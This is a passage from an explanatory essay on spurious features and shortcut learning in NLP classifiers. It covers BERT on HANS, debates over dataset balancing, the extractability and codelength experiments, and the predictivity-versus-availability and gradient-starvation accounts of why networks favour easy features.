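It might have done this by memorising the templates. To find out, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time withholding six of the thirty kinds of pair and testing BERT on those six. Some of the results were:

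| Withheld kind of pair | Correct answer | Trained on MultiNLI only | With the other HANS-like pairs added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object exchanged | Does not follow | 0% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | Does not follow | 25% | 97% |
| Relative clause | Does not follow | 18% | 84% |
| Opening adverb, such as "probably" | Does not follow | 8% | 84% |
| Conjunction | Does not follow | 39% | 8% |
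| Passive premise | Does not follow | 0% | 0% |
| Passive premise | Follows | 100% | 0% |

The first four rows are good evidence for the Missed Connection Hypothesis, since BERT could hardly have learned these constructions from templates it never saw. With passives, however, BERT seems to have learned a new surface rule from the added data. It rejected all passives when that data contained only ones whose hypothesis doesn't follow, including those it had previously got right, and accepted all passives when the data contained only ones whose hypothesis does follow.

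Transfer to another dataset was also uneven. On a set of overlapping comparative sentences that other researchers had written, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, warn that a model may improve on a challenge set by learning that set's particular distribution. In their experiments, BERT learned inferences such as "more than 7 years" to "more than 2 years", but did not generalise well to ranges of numbers absent from its training examples. (Min and colleagues later improved several constructions with only about 400 subject-object swaps, though passives remained poor.)

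### What a score on conflict cases leaves open

A model can fail a conflict case because it follows the spurious feature or because the target feature is unusually hard to work out in that example. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show how much this difficulty can matter by comparing HANS with ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. For non-entailed pairs, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%.

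Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS tests constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and "probably", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliarity. The MultiNLI figures may also overstate the model's ability, since a rule about negation would get many of those pairs right. I think it's safest to treat reliance as a property of a model together with a set of conflict cases, and not to describe the whole model with a single percentage.

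HANS contains no target-only examples, in which the premise entails the hypothesis but the words don't overlap. A model that answers "follows" only when there is both entailment and word overlap would therefore score 100% on HANS, but would wrongly reject valid inferences that use new words.

### Is "not" a spurious feature?

The word "not" is harder to classify as a spurious feature than overlap is. Crowd workers often wrote contradictions by negating the premise, so "not" predicts the label partly because of how they wrote the examples. But the word is also part of what the sentence means. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Deleting "not" removes the contradiction, so a model needs the word to do the task.

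Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, find three uses of "spurious" in the literature. Some researchers mean a correlation that exists for no apparent reason, such as the one between the word "cat" and the contradiction label in SNLI. Others mean a correlation that doesn't carry over to new contexts, and a third group counts every correlation between a single word and a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that it is somewhat subjective whether "not" meets the first definition.

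The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that tests language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. For every word $x_i$ and every label $y$ in the set of labels $Y$,

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

Gardner and colleagues argue that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear under negation or in sarcasm, and a competent speaker wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. By this standard, "not" and "amazing" are both spurious whenever they predict the label. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting real reviews can usefully exploit "amazing", but they want to find out whether a machine understands language.

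They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose that 200 candidate examples contain a word, 100 with each of two labels, and that the people collecting the data discard a fraction $r$ of those with label 0. This leaves 100 examples with label 1 and $100(1-r)$ with label 0, so

$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, two-thirds of the remaining examples have label 1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this proportion, but makes it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test each word with the statistic

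$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of a label among the word's $n$ occurrences and $p_0$ is the share expected under balance (one-third for SNLI). A share of 36% gives a $z$ of only 0.6 for a word that occurs 100 times, but 5.7 for one that occurs 10,000 times. Many words in SNLI fail this test, including ones as ordinary as "for" and "to".

One experiment tested whether models had learned these correlations by giving a model fine-tuned on SNLI a single word as one sentence and leaving the other empty. Words with a high $z$ for a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with low-$z$ words. This shows that the model learned the correlations, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on them, because even a good model has no other information to use when its input is a single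 word.

### The case against perfect balance

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing single words still lets a model rely on word combinations, while balancing every combination leaves it nothing to learn. Take a sentiment dataset with four training examples: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word occurs once with each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the pairs, and may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would require "not good" to be positive as often as negative, and a model could then learn nothing about sentiment from these examples. If the longest text in a dataset has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ words removes everything there is to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether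 some intermediate degree of balancing would be useful.

Serrano and colleagues tried this on real data by giving some training examples more weight than others. For SNLI, they adjusted the weights to bring 3,866 words closer to an even split between labels. The average deviation fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points, but for a sample of two-word phrases it rose from 5.9 to 12.2. RoBERTa-large still did better on the usual labels after training on the reweighted data. Since the reweighting left much of the single-word imbalance in place, SNLI is not a very strong test. On a dataset of duplicate questions, the deviation fell much further, from 15.4 to 4.7 points, and the bias was still clearly detectable. (The tests measure how certain the bias is, and don't show how much of it remained.)

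The word "nobody" shows one reason why reweighting might not work. For the three labels to have equal weight, each of the 13 examples that aren't contradictions would need, on average, about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, and the model would still have only those 13 different sentences to learn from. Deleting examples also has problems. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign that the label is something else.

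Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that perfect balance would be undesirable even if someone achieved it. People fill gaps in a text with default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model that had never learned them would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they see good reason to keep a model from learning.

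Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, asks whether changing a word changes the label. Suppose that "amazing" correlates with positive sentiment in a set of reviews, and so does "pizza", because the reviewers like pizza. Changing "The pizza was amazing" to "The movie was amazing" preserves the sentiment, but changing it to "The pizza was greasy" does not. The correlation with "pizza" would also reverse among reviewers who dislike pizza, whereas it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as criticism.

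Eisenstein shows that a feature can meet either the causal criterion or the statistical one without meeting the other. "Pizza" predicts the label, although changing the word doesn't affect the label. If reviewers use a negated verb in exactly half of their positive reviews ("isn't disappointing") and half of their negative ones ("isn't delicious"), neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses it. With any other proportions, at least one of them is predictive. A larger grammar adds more conditions like this, so real text will almost never be perfectly balanced. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious features requires knowledge of the task.

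His analysis doesn't completely settle the status of "not", because both criteria treat a negated verb in the same way as an adjective like "delicious". Joshi and colleagues get further by measuring two things for each word and label $y$:

$$\text{necessity} = P(\text{label changes if we replace the word} \mid \text{word present, label } y)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\text{label becomes } y \text{ if we add the word} \mid \text{word absent, label not } y)$$

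Joshi and colleagues classify features by necessity (how likely the label is to change if the feature is changed) and sufficiency (how likely adding the feature is to produce the label). "Titanic" in a film review scores low on both, while "not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency. They group word overlap with "not", because replacing a shared word in an entailed hypothesis usually breaks the entailment ("The actor paid the doctor" becomes "The teacher paid the doctor"). They call any feature with low sufficiency spurious, which taken strictly would cover almost every word in the language. The useful part of their scheme is the distinction between irrelevant and necessary features, although measuring it properly requires people to relabel altered examples.

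This distinction determines which test to use. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't affect the label and check that the prediction stays the same. This works for "Titanic", but removing "not" should often change a good model's answer. A test for harmful reliance on "not" has to keep the word and change the rest of the example. For instance, "The man is not awake" contradicts "The man is reading" but follows from "The man is asleep". A model that answers "contradiction" both times may be treating "not" as sufficient for contradiction. Testing many such pairs would show whether it does so consistently.

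## Extractability: predicting which feature a fine-tuned model will use

BERT relied on word overlap on HANS even though its fine-tuning data contained counterexamples and its vectors seem to have contained the syntactic information it needed. McCoy and colleagues fixed much of this by adding more counterexamples, but that doesn't explain why BERT needed so many. Lovering and colleagues proposed an explanation that also predicts which feature a fine-tuned model will use.

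Their hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model's use of the target feature depends on the counterexample rate and on the relative extractability of the two features,

$$R = \frac{L(s)}{L(t)}$$

where $L(s)$ and $L(t)$ are the codelengths of the spurious and target features. If $R$ is 1, the two are equally easy to learn. If $R$ is 0.1, the target takes ten times as many bits. The higher $R$ is, the fewer counterexamples the model should need before it follows the target.

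### An experiment with number sequences

Lovering and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task for which they could build all four kinds of example. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of a 2. The target was one of four other features, and the label was 1 whenever the target feature was present.

| Target feature | Spurious codelength (thousands of bits) | Target codelength (thousands of bits) | $R$ |
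| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Has two equal neighbours anywhere | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The classifier was a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. It had no pre-training, so these codelengths measure how easily it learns each feature from scratch. The training set had 200,000 sequences, half "both" and half "neither". Lovering and colleagues replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of these with spurious-only sequences and tested the network on 1,000 new sequences of each of the four kinds.

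The easy target feature is the presence of a 1. Without counterexamples, every training sequence contains both a 1 and a 2 or neither, so the network can look for either number. At a counterexample rate of 0.1%, 200 of the 200,000 sequences contain a 2 but no 1, and their label is 0. A network that looks for a 2 gets these wrong, but it can correct the errors by looking for a 1, which is just as easy. At this rate the LSTM made no errors, even on target-only sequences, which contain a 1 but no 2. It could have fit all the training data and still mislabeled those sequences by learning to output the label 1 only when both numbers are present.

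Now suppose the target is that the first number equals the last. To detect this, the network has to store the first number while it processes eight others, then compare it with the last, for any number in the vocabulary. Detecting a 2 is far easier and still gives the right answer on 99.9% of the training data when the counterexample rate is 0.1%. For this target, the LSTM kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data. With enough counterexamples, it learned to recognise the target in sequences that contained a 2, but not in sequences without one.

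This agrees with the hypothesis, but the experiment in effect compares one easy target with three hard ones that have nearly the same $R$. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that more features with a wider spread would help. The spurious feature's codelength also hardly changes from row to row, so the results would look the same if only the target's difficulty mattered.

Two of the codelengths are higher than 200,000 bits, the number needed to send the labels without a classifier, because the classifiers trained on the first small blocks overfitted and made confident wrong predictions. The exact figures for the hard targets therefore mean little, but they are so far above the 290 bits for "contains a 1" that the comparison still holds.

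### The same test on English sentences

The second experiment used pre-trained models and a task called linguistic acceptability, in which the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical. Lovering and colleagues generated the sentences from simple grammars for three constructions:

| Construction | One of its spurious features | Both features (acceptable) | Spurious only (unacceptable) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
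| Subject-verb agreement | Noun before the verb is singular | "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" | "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" |
| Negative polarity item | Sentence contains a negation word | "No student who was wrong ever resigned" | "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" |
| Filler-gap dependency | Main verb is in the past tense | "I knew what he recognized yesterday" | "I knew what he recognized someone yesterday" |

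Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any", which need a suitable context, usually a negation that covers them. In the unacceptable example, "not" is inside the relative clause, so it doesn't cover "ever". In a filler-gap dependency, a word such as "what" stands in for a missing object later in the sentence, so putting "someone" in that position makes the sentence ungrammatical.

By combining the constructions with cues such as sentence length, particular words, tense, and singular or plural nouns, they made 20 pairs of target and spurious features. Seven involved agreement, four polarity items and nine filler-gap dependencies. The pairs differ widely in relative extractability. These are four of them, with codelengths for BERT (the ratios follow from the published codelengths):

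| Target feature | Spurious feature | Spurious codelength (bits) | Target codelength (bits) | $R$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | Sentence opens with a particular word, such as "often" | 12 | 150 | 0.08 |
| Polarity item | Sentence contains a negation word | 46 | 225 | 0.20 |
| Filler-gap | Tense of the main verb | 159 | 278 | 0.57 |
| Agreement | Verb agrees with the nearest noun | 305 | 113 | 2.70 |

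Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pre-trained models from 2018 and 2019 (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5), along with an LSTM that used GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They used the same counterexample rates as before. Each training set started from 2,000 sentences, half "both" and half "neither", so a rate of 0.1% means about two sentences and 1% means about twenty. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

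In an earlier version of the paper, Lovering and colleagues summarised each pair by the lowest counterexample rate at which the model's test F-score exceeded 0.99, then computed the rank correlation between this rate and $R$. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Under the hypothesis, the correlation should be negative, because models should need fewer counterexamples when the target is relatively easy. The final version mainly uses the average F-score over all the counterexample rates, which should correlate positively with $R$.

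| Model | $R$ and lowest sufficient rate, earlier version | $R$ and lowest sufficient rate, final version | $R$ and average F-score, final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.79 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.71 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.55 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.29 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | −0.48 | 0.14 |

All the correlations have the predicted sign, though in the final version GPT-2's correlation of −0.29 and both of the LSTM's correlations aren't statistically significant. The LSTM could learn only 11 of the 20 tasks, and for most of those it needed a rate of 50%. The lowest sufficient rate is also a coarse measure, since it can take only seven values.

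The learning curves show the pattern more directly. When the target feature was much harder to extract than the spurious one, the pre-trained models kept accepting spurious-only sentences until counterexamples were common. When the target was easier to extract, their inductive bias was enough for them to reject such sentences even without counterexamples in training. T5 needed more counterexamples than BERT, but Lovering and colleagues are cautious about interpreting this difference because they gave T5 a classification layer, although it was pre-trained to answer in text.

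A model's inability to learn the target feature can't explain these results, because the paper's final version leaves out every pair for which a classifier trained on one feature alone scored below 90%. This removed two of the 20 pairs for the pre-trained models. Including them raises the correlation from 0.57 to 0.67 for T5 and from 0.79 to 0.83 for BERT. The paper also reports that accuracy on the separate features didn't predict which one a model would follow, which is a good reason to use codelength.

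### What the argument assumes

To get from these correlations to the claim that extractability after pre-training predicts which feature a model will use, one needs several premises:

1. A feature's codelength measures how available pre-training has made it.
2. The target's codelength is a separate measurement from the behaviour it predicts.
3. The comparison between the features matters, and not just the difficulty of one of them.
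4. A model that does well on the test sentences uses the target feature.
5. The relationship carries over to tasks with several spurious features at once.

Anyone who hopes to change a model's behaviour by changing extractability needs a further premise, that the relationship is causal.

### The codelengths measure ease of fine-tuning

Voita and Titov kept the model's weights frozen when they measured codelength, but Lovering and colleagues let training change all of them, so their codelengths measure how quickly the whole network learns to detect a feature during fine-tuning. A feature could be easy for a linear probe to read from the vectors but slow to learn through fine-tuning, or the reverse.

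The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* gives each feature a score that predicts whether a classifier will follow it over a competing feature. It finds that scores for probes correlate only weakly with scores for fine-tuned models.

Training the whole network is a sensible way to predict the outcome of fine-tuning because it involves the same process, but it narrows the claim. Lovering and colleagues present their result as a link between probing classifiers and challenge sets. However, the probes that found syntax in BERT used frozen vectors, and the experiment never tests whether codelengths from frozen vectors would predict fine-tuning outcomes. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also notes that a codelength depends on the probe and on the datasets used for both the probe and the model. Here it also depends on the learning rate and the rest of the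 fine-tuning recipe, so it isn't a property of pre-training alone.

### How much of the correlation the method guarantees

The most direct way to measure the target's codelength is to train a classifier to separate target-only from "neither" examples, since the spurious feature is absent from both. Lovering and colleagues had no target-only sentences in English, so they trained the classifier to separate "both" from "spurious only" examples, where the spurious feature is always present and only the target differs. They could compare the two methods on the number sequences, and both ranked the four targets in the same order. The methods differed most on "first number equals last", which came to 398,000 bits with the substitute method and 607,000 with the direct one.

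The substitute is therefore a reasonable measure of the target's difficulty, but it closely resembles the task whose outcome it predicts. In fine-tuning, the model has to give label 1 to "both" examples and label 0 to "neither" and "spurious only". It can separate "both" from "neither" with either feature, and errors on these were low throughout. The hard part is separating "both" from "spurious only", and the classifier used to compute the codelength makes the same distinction. The target's codelength summarizes how fast the model learns this distinction in isolation, and the average F-score largely summarizes how well the model does so when counterexamples are scarcer. A model that has difficulty with one will tend to have difficulty with the other, even if it is not especially prone to using the spurious feature. Since the target's codelength is the denominator of $R$, some correlation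 between $R$ and the average F-score would follow.

The same can't be said of the numerator. The spurious feature's codelength comes from separating "spurious only" from "neither", and these have the same label in fine-tuning, so the task never requires the model to tell them apart. If the spurious codelength predicts performance, that is real evidence that the features compete. The final version of the paper reports how well each codelength predicts the average F-score by itself:

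| Model | Target codelength alone | Spurious codelength alone | Ratio $R$ | Difference $L(s) - L(t)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

For RoBERTa, the near-circularity explains very little. The target feature's codelength has no significant correlation with performance, and the spurious feature's codelength predicts performance almost as well as the ratio does. For BERT and GPT-2, the two codelengths together predict performance better than either one alone.

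T5 is the exception, because its performance depends strongly on how hard the target feature is to extract and hardly at all on how easy the spurious feature is. The target's codelength alone would have predicted T5's behaviour better than the ratio did. Lovering and colleagues write that relative extractability does better "in most cases", which is accurate, but the T5 results don't support their hypothesis over the simpler idea that hard targets need more training data. The T5 results are also the ones that could most easily be an artefact of the measurement method.

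The paper doesn't report a partial correlation with the target's codelength held fixed, which would show how much the spurious feature adds in each model. Another option would be to compare tasks that share a construction. For the three simpler agreement tasks, BERT's target codelengths lie between 93 and 150 bits, while its spurious codelengths are 12, 77 and 305 bits, so differences in its behaviour on those tasks would come mostly from the spurious feature.

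The 20 pairs also provide less evidence than 20 independent pairs would, because they share constructions. In BERT, all seven agreement tasks have target codelengths below 200 bits, and all but one of the other thirteen are above 200. A correlation with the target's codelength could therefore largely reflect the single fact that BERT learns agreement more easily than the other two constructions. The usual significance tests treat the pairs as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of these correlations.

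### The missing target-only test

Like HANS, the test set in the language experiment has no target-only sentences, so a model that accepts a sentence only when both features are present would get a perfect F-score. A high score therefore shows that the model doesn't accept sentences with only the spurious feature, but not that it would accept sentences with only the target feature.

Target-only sentences are hard to write for some of these constructions. "Ever" needs a trigger such as "no" or "not", so a sentence that uses it correctly always contains a word that a model could memorise. A filler-gap dependency also needs a word like "what" or "who". Target-only sentences are possible for agreement. "The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman" is acceptable, and the noun before the verb is plural. Lovering and colleagues agree that including target-only examples where possible would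 have strengthened their case.

*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, shows how much this kind of test can matter. They trained 1,191 small LSTMs on number sequences with the same four target features, varying the numbers of spurious-only and target-only examples separately. Adding spurious-only examples clearly improved accuracy on spurious-only test cases (regression coefficient 0.37), but the effect on target-only test cases was not distinguishable from zero (0.03). With the hardest target, two equal neighbours, the networks stopped relying on the 2 once spurious-only examples were as common as "both" examples, but they didn't learn the target properly. With ten or fewer target-only examples in the training data, accuracy on target-only test cases didn't improve however many spurious-only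 examples were added.

They also found that adding a few counterexamples can shift a network from one poor rule to another. As they added target-only examples, up to about 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on target-only and "both" test cases but stayed flat or fell on the other two kinds. This pattern would be expected if the networks had moved from "no 2, so label 0" towards "no 2, so label 1", which still relies on the 2. Testing only the target-only cases would have shown an improvement.

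These LSTMs had no pre-training, and a pre-trained model might learn to use the target feature more readily. The language experiment does not settle whether it would. This gap is important because real data often contain spurious-only counterexamples but seldom target-only ones.

### One spurious feature, at a fixed frequency

Each task in the experiments has one spurious feature. That feature can be as broad as "contains any of these words", as it is in some of the tasks, but real datasets contain many separate cues. If developers add counterexamples to one cue, a model can rely on another, such as the negation rule in MultiNLI. To predict the outcome from codelengths, one would have to measure every plausible cue and know how cues combine, which these experiments didn't test.

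The counterexample rate is also hard to apply to real data. In the experiments, about half of the training examples have the spurious feature, so at a counterexample rate of 5%, a rule based on that feature fails on about 10% of the examples it covers. The overlap rule fails about as often in MultiNLI, but fully overlapping pairs are so rare there that the counterexamples make up less than 0.1% of the dataset. MultiNLI therefore resembles the 5% condition in how often the rule fails, but its counterexample rate, as Lovering and colleagues define it, is below their lowest nonzero condition. We can't determine from the experiments which comparison is right, because the two quantities rise together in them. Jha and colleagues note a similar uncertainty about their own results. Because they kept the size of their initial training set fixed, they can't say whether the number of counterexamples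 matters or their share of the data.

Lovering and colleagues also did not measure the codelengths of word overlap and entailment. They extrapolated their explanation of BERT's failure on HANS from grammaticality judgements on generated sentences. The explanation is plausible, since overlap is presumably much easier for BERT to learn than entailment.

### Correlation and cause

Lovering and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that extractability causes feature use. Something else might make a feature both quick to learn in isolation and more likely to be used over competing features, in which case raising its extractability by other means might not change the model's behaviour. They suggest testing this by training a model on an intermediate task before fine-tuning. Training on syntactic parsing, for example, might make syntactic features easier to extract. If extractability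 does cause feature use, the model should then need fewer counterexamples to use those features. Other researchers have since tested the prediction with reinforcement learning and newer models.

Extractability can fail to explain how search systems behave. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 dense retrievers from 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. Dense retrievers turn queries and documents into vectors and rank the documents by how well the vectors match. Using frozen vectors, the researchers measured how compactly a probe could encode the gender and occupation of the person a text described. Neither measurement correlated with performance on the two most widely used retrieval datasets.

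On a subset of queries that depend on gender, such as those asking for the first female holder of an office, the extractability of gender did correlate strongly with performance. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed gender information by projection, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. Performance fell by 5 points on these queries but stayed the same on queries about people with no gender specified, so the retrievers used gender information when a query required it.

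The retrievers also performed differently on queries about women and queries about men. The gap remained after gender information was removed, which suggests that the models weren't using gender as a shortcut, even though it was much easier to extract than occupation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that the gap came from the queries or the documents. The study didn't test the hypothesis directly, since it neither set up two features to compete nor varied the counterexample rate. But it does show that finding a highly extractable feature and a suggestive error pattern in the same model isn't enough to establish that the feature explains the errors.

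### When a feature is encoded well enough

Studies usually use probes to test whether a model encodes a feature better than a baseline does. Lovering and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a model encodes a feature sufficiently if the feature is as available to it as the text's surface features. If a model can identify who did what to whom as easily as it can identify which words are present, it may need few or no counterexamples to use a rule based on those roles instead of one based on the words. In terms of codelength, $R$ should be at least 1 when the competing feature is a surface feature.

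In nine of the 20 tasks, the spurious feature is sentence length or the presence of particular words. According to the published codelengths, BERT's $R$ exceeds 1 in only two of these, both filler-gap tasks with a word cue, and lies between 0.06 and 0.51 in the other seven. BERT can learn all of these targets with high accuracy, so they would count as encoded by the usual standard.

Whether a model encodes agreement well enough depends on the surface feature that competes with it. For the harder set of agreement sentences, agreement takes about twice as many bits to extract as length does, but about fifteen times as many as an opening word. Any claim that a model encodes agreement well enough therefore has to name the competing features, and a cue that nobody measured could be easier to extract than all of them.

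Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not bring out a feature the new task needs if pre-training hasn't made it extractable enough, although developers often assume that fine-tuning teaches a model whatever features it needs. In these experiments the models could learn each feature separately. When both were available, though, an easy feature could keep a model from using a hard one, because following the easy one already gave the right answer on most of the training data. From earlier results, Jha and colleagues had suggested that making good features easier to extract might help more than adding counterexamples.

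## Where a model's preference between features comes from

Relative extractability helps predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use, but it doesn't explain why training favours the easier feature, especially one that gives wrong answers on some of the training data. Part of the preference comes from the training process, since networks trained from random weights, without pre-training, already tend to favour easy features. Pre-training changes which features are easy to extract, and perhaps also which ones a model favours.

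### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, so a feature that indicates the right label in 90% of examples has a predictivity of 0.9. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. If only predictivity mattered, a model trained on MultiNLI would not favor word overlap over entailment.

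An earlier experiment had shown that predictivity alone doesn't explain a model's preference between features. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can detect. The other 16 carried a hard feature based on exclusive or (XOR). The XOR of two digits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so neither digit alone helps predict the result, and a network needs a hidden layer to compute it.

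Hermann and Lampinen had the hard feature match the label 90% of the time and varied how often the easy feature matched it, from 50% to 100%. To measure how much the network relied on one feature, they tested it on strings in which the other had no relation to the label. The network was able to learn the hard feature, since it used that feature when the easy one was nearly useless. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on it, even though the hard feature was wrong half as often.

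They saw a related pattern in images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In two standard image networks with random weights, linear probes read colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. After training on images in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the probes read colour much better than shape. With shape and texture, they read shape better. So the feature that was easier to read before training came out ahead in both cases. (These image results concern what the networks encode. Only the experiment with digits measured which feature the network relied on.)

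### When an easy feature beats a reliable one

Hermann and colleagues went further by setting availability directly. In their artificial data, each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut feature and $z_c$ for the core feature (their names for the spurious and target features, although here the core feature is also sometimes wrong). Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance 1, so its sign usually matches the label. The value of $\mu$ determines the predictivity $\rho$:

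$$\rho = \Pr(\mathrm{sign}(z) = y) = \Phi(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $\mu$ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a $\mu$ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

The network never receives $z_s$ and $z_c$ themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ sets the relative availability of the two features. Raising it to 64 makes the shortcut feature much larger in the input but adds no information about the label. (Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by passing a feature through random nonlinear layers, which makes it harder to recover.)

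Some use of the shortcut feature is legitimate in these data. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and the correlation of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues used, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut feature, but doesn't ignore the shortcut. They therefore compare each network with that classifier. They ask for predictions $\hat y$ at $n = 900$ points, evenly spread over all combinations of the two features, and compute

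$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

with predictions coded as +1 and −1. The result is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut feature and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the best classifier's.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut feature was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Purely linear networks had relatively little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

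A linear model is unbiased here because, if a feature becomes twice as large, the model can halve the corresponding weight and make exactly the same predictions. The two classes also overlap in these data, so the loss has one best solution, and a linear model trained for long enough will approach it whatever the scale of the features.

Hermann and colleagues prove a version of the contrast for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They use the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of a wide network as a simpler regression problem. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any scale. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to a feature with a predictivity of 0.7 ($\mu = 0.52$) than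 to one with a predictivity of 0.9 once the first is about 2.4 times as large. The proof assumes that examples of each class vary little and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It establishes only the direction of the bias and is a weak guide to its size, partly because the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

The experiments also included images. In one set, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and a standard image network favoured the larger object even when its colour was less predictive. In another, networks learned to classify birds in images whose backgrounds predicted the kind of bird to varying degrees, and the networks relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Hermann and colleagues infer that the background was more available. That inference is close to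 circular by itself, but they then tested it by removing either patches of the background or its colour, which raised accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds.

These manipulations are evidence that making a feature easier to extract causes a network to rely on it more, which Lovering and colleagues could only suggest. But the evidence comes from vectors and images, and a property like subject-verb agreement has no obvious equivalent of a feature's size in the input.

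### Gradient starvation

One explanation for this preference is that learning an easy feature can reduce the loss so quickly that little gradient is left for learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and analyzed how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose that an easy feature and a hard feature both match the label in every training example, and that the model adds up their contributions, $u$ from the easy feature and $v$ from the hard one, to get a score for the correct label. The logistic loss, which is the two-label version of the usual fine-tuning loss, is $\log(1 + e^{-(u+v)})$. The size of its slope is

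$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{u+v}}$$

Gradient descent increases both contributions in proportion to $g$. Let the easy one grow ten times as fast, which happens in a linear model if that feature is about three times as large in the input:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = g, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 0.1\,g$$

The table below shows how the contributions change, starting from zero. The last column gives the hard feature's contribution when the easy feature is absent from the training data.

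| Training time | Easy feature, $u$ | Hard feature, $v$ | Slope, $g$ | Hard feature if trained alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.07 | 0.21 | 0.093 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 4.24 | 0.42 | 0.009 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 6.36 | 0.64 | 0.0009 | 4.57 |

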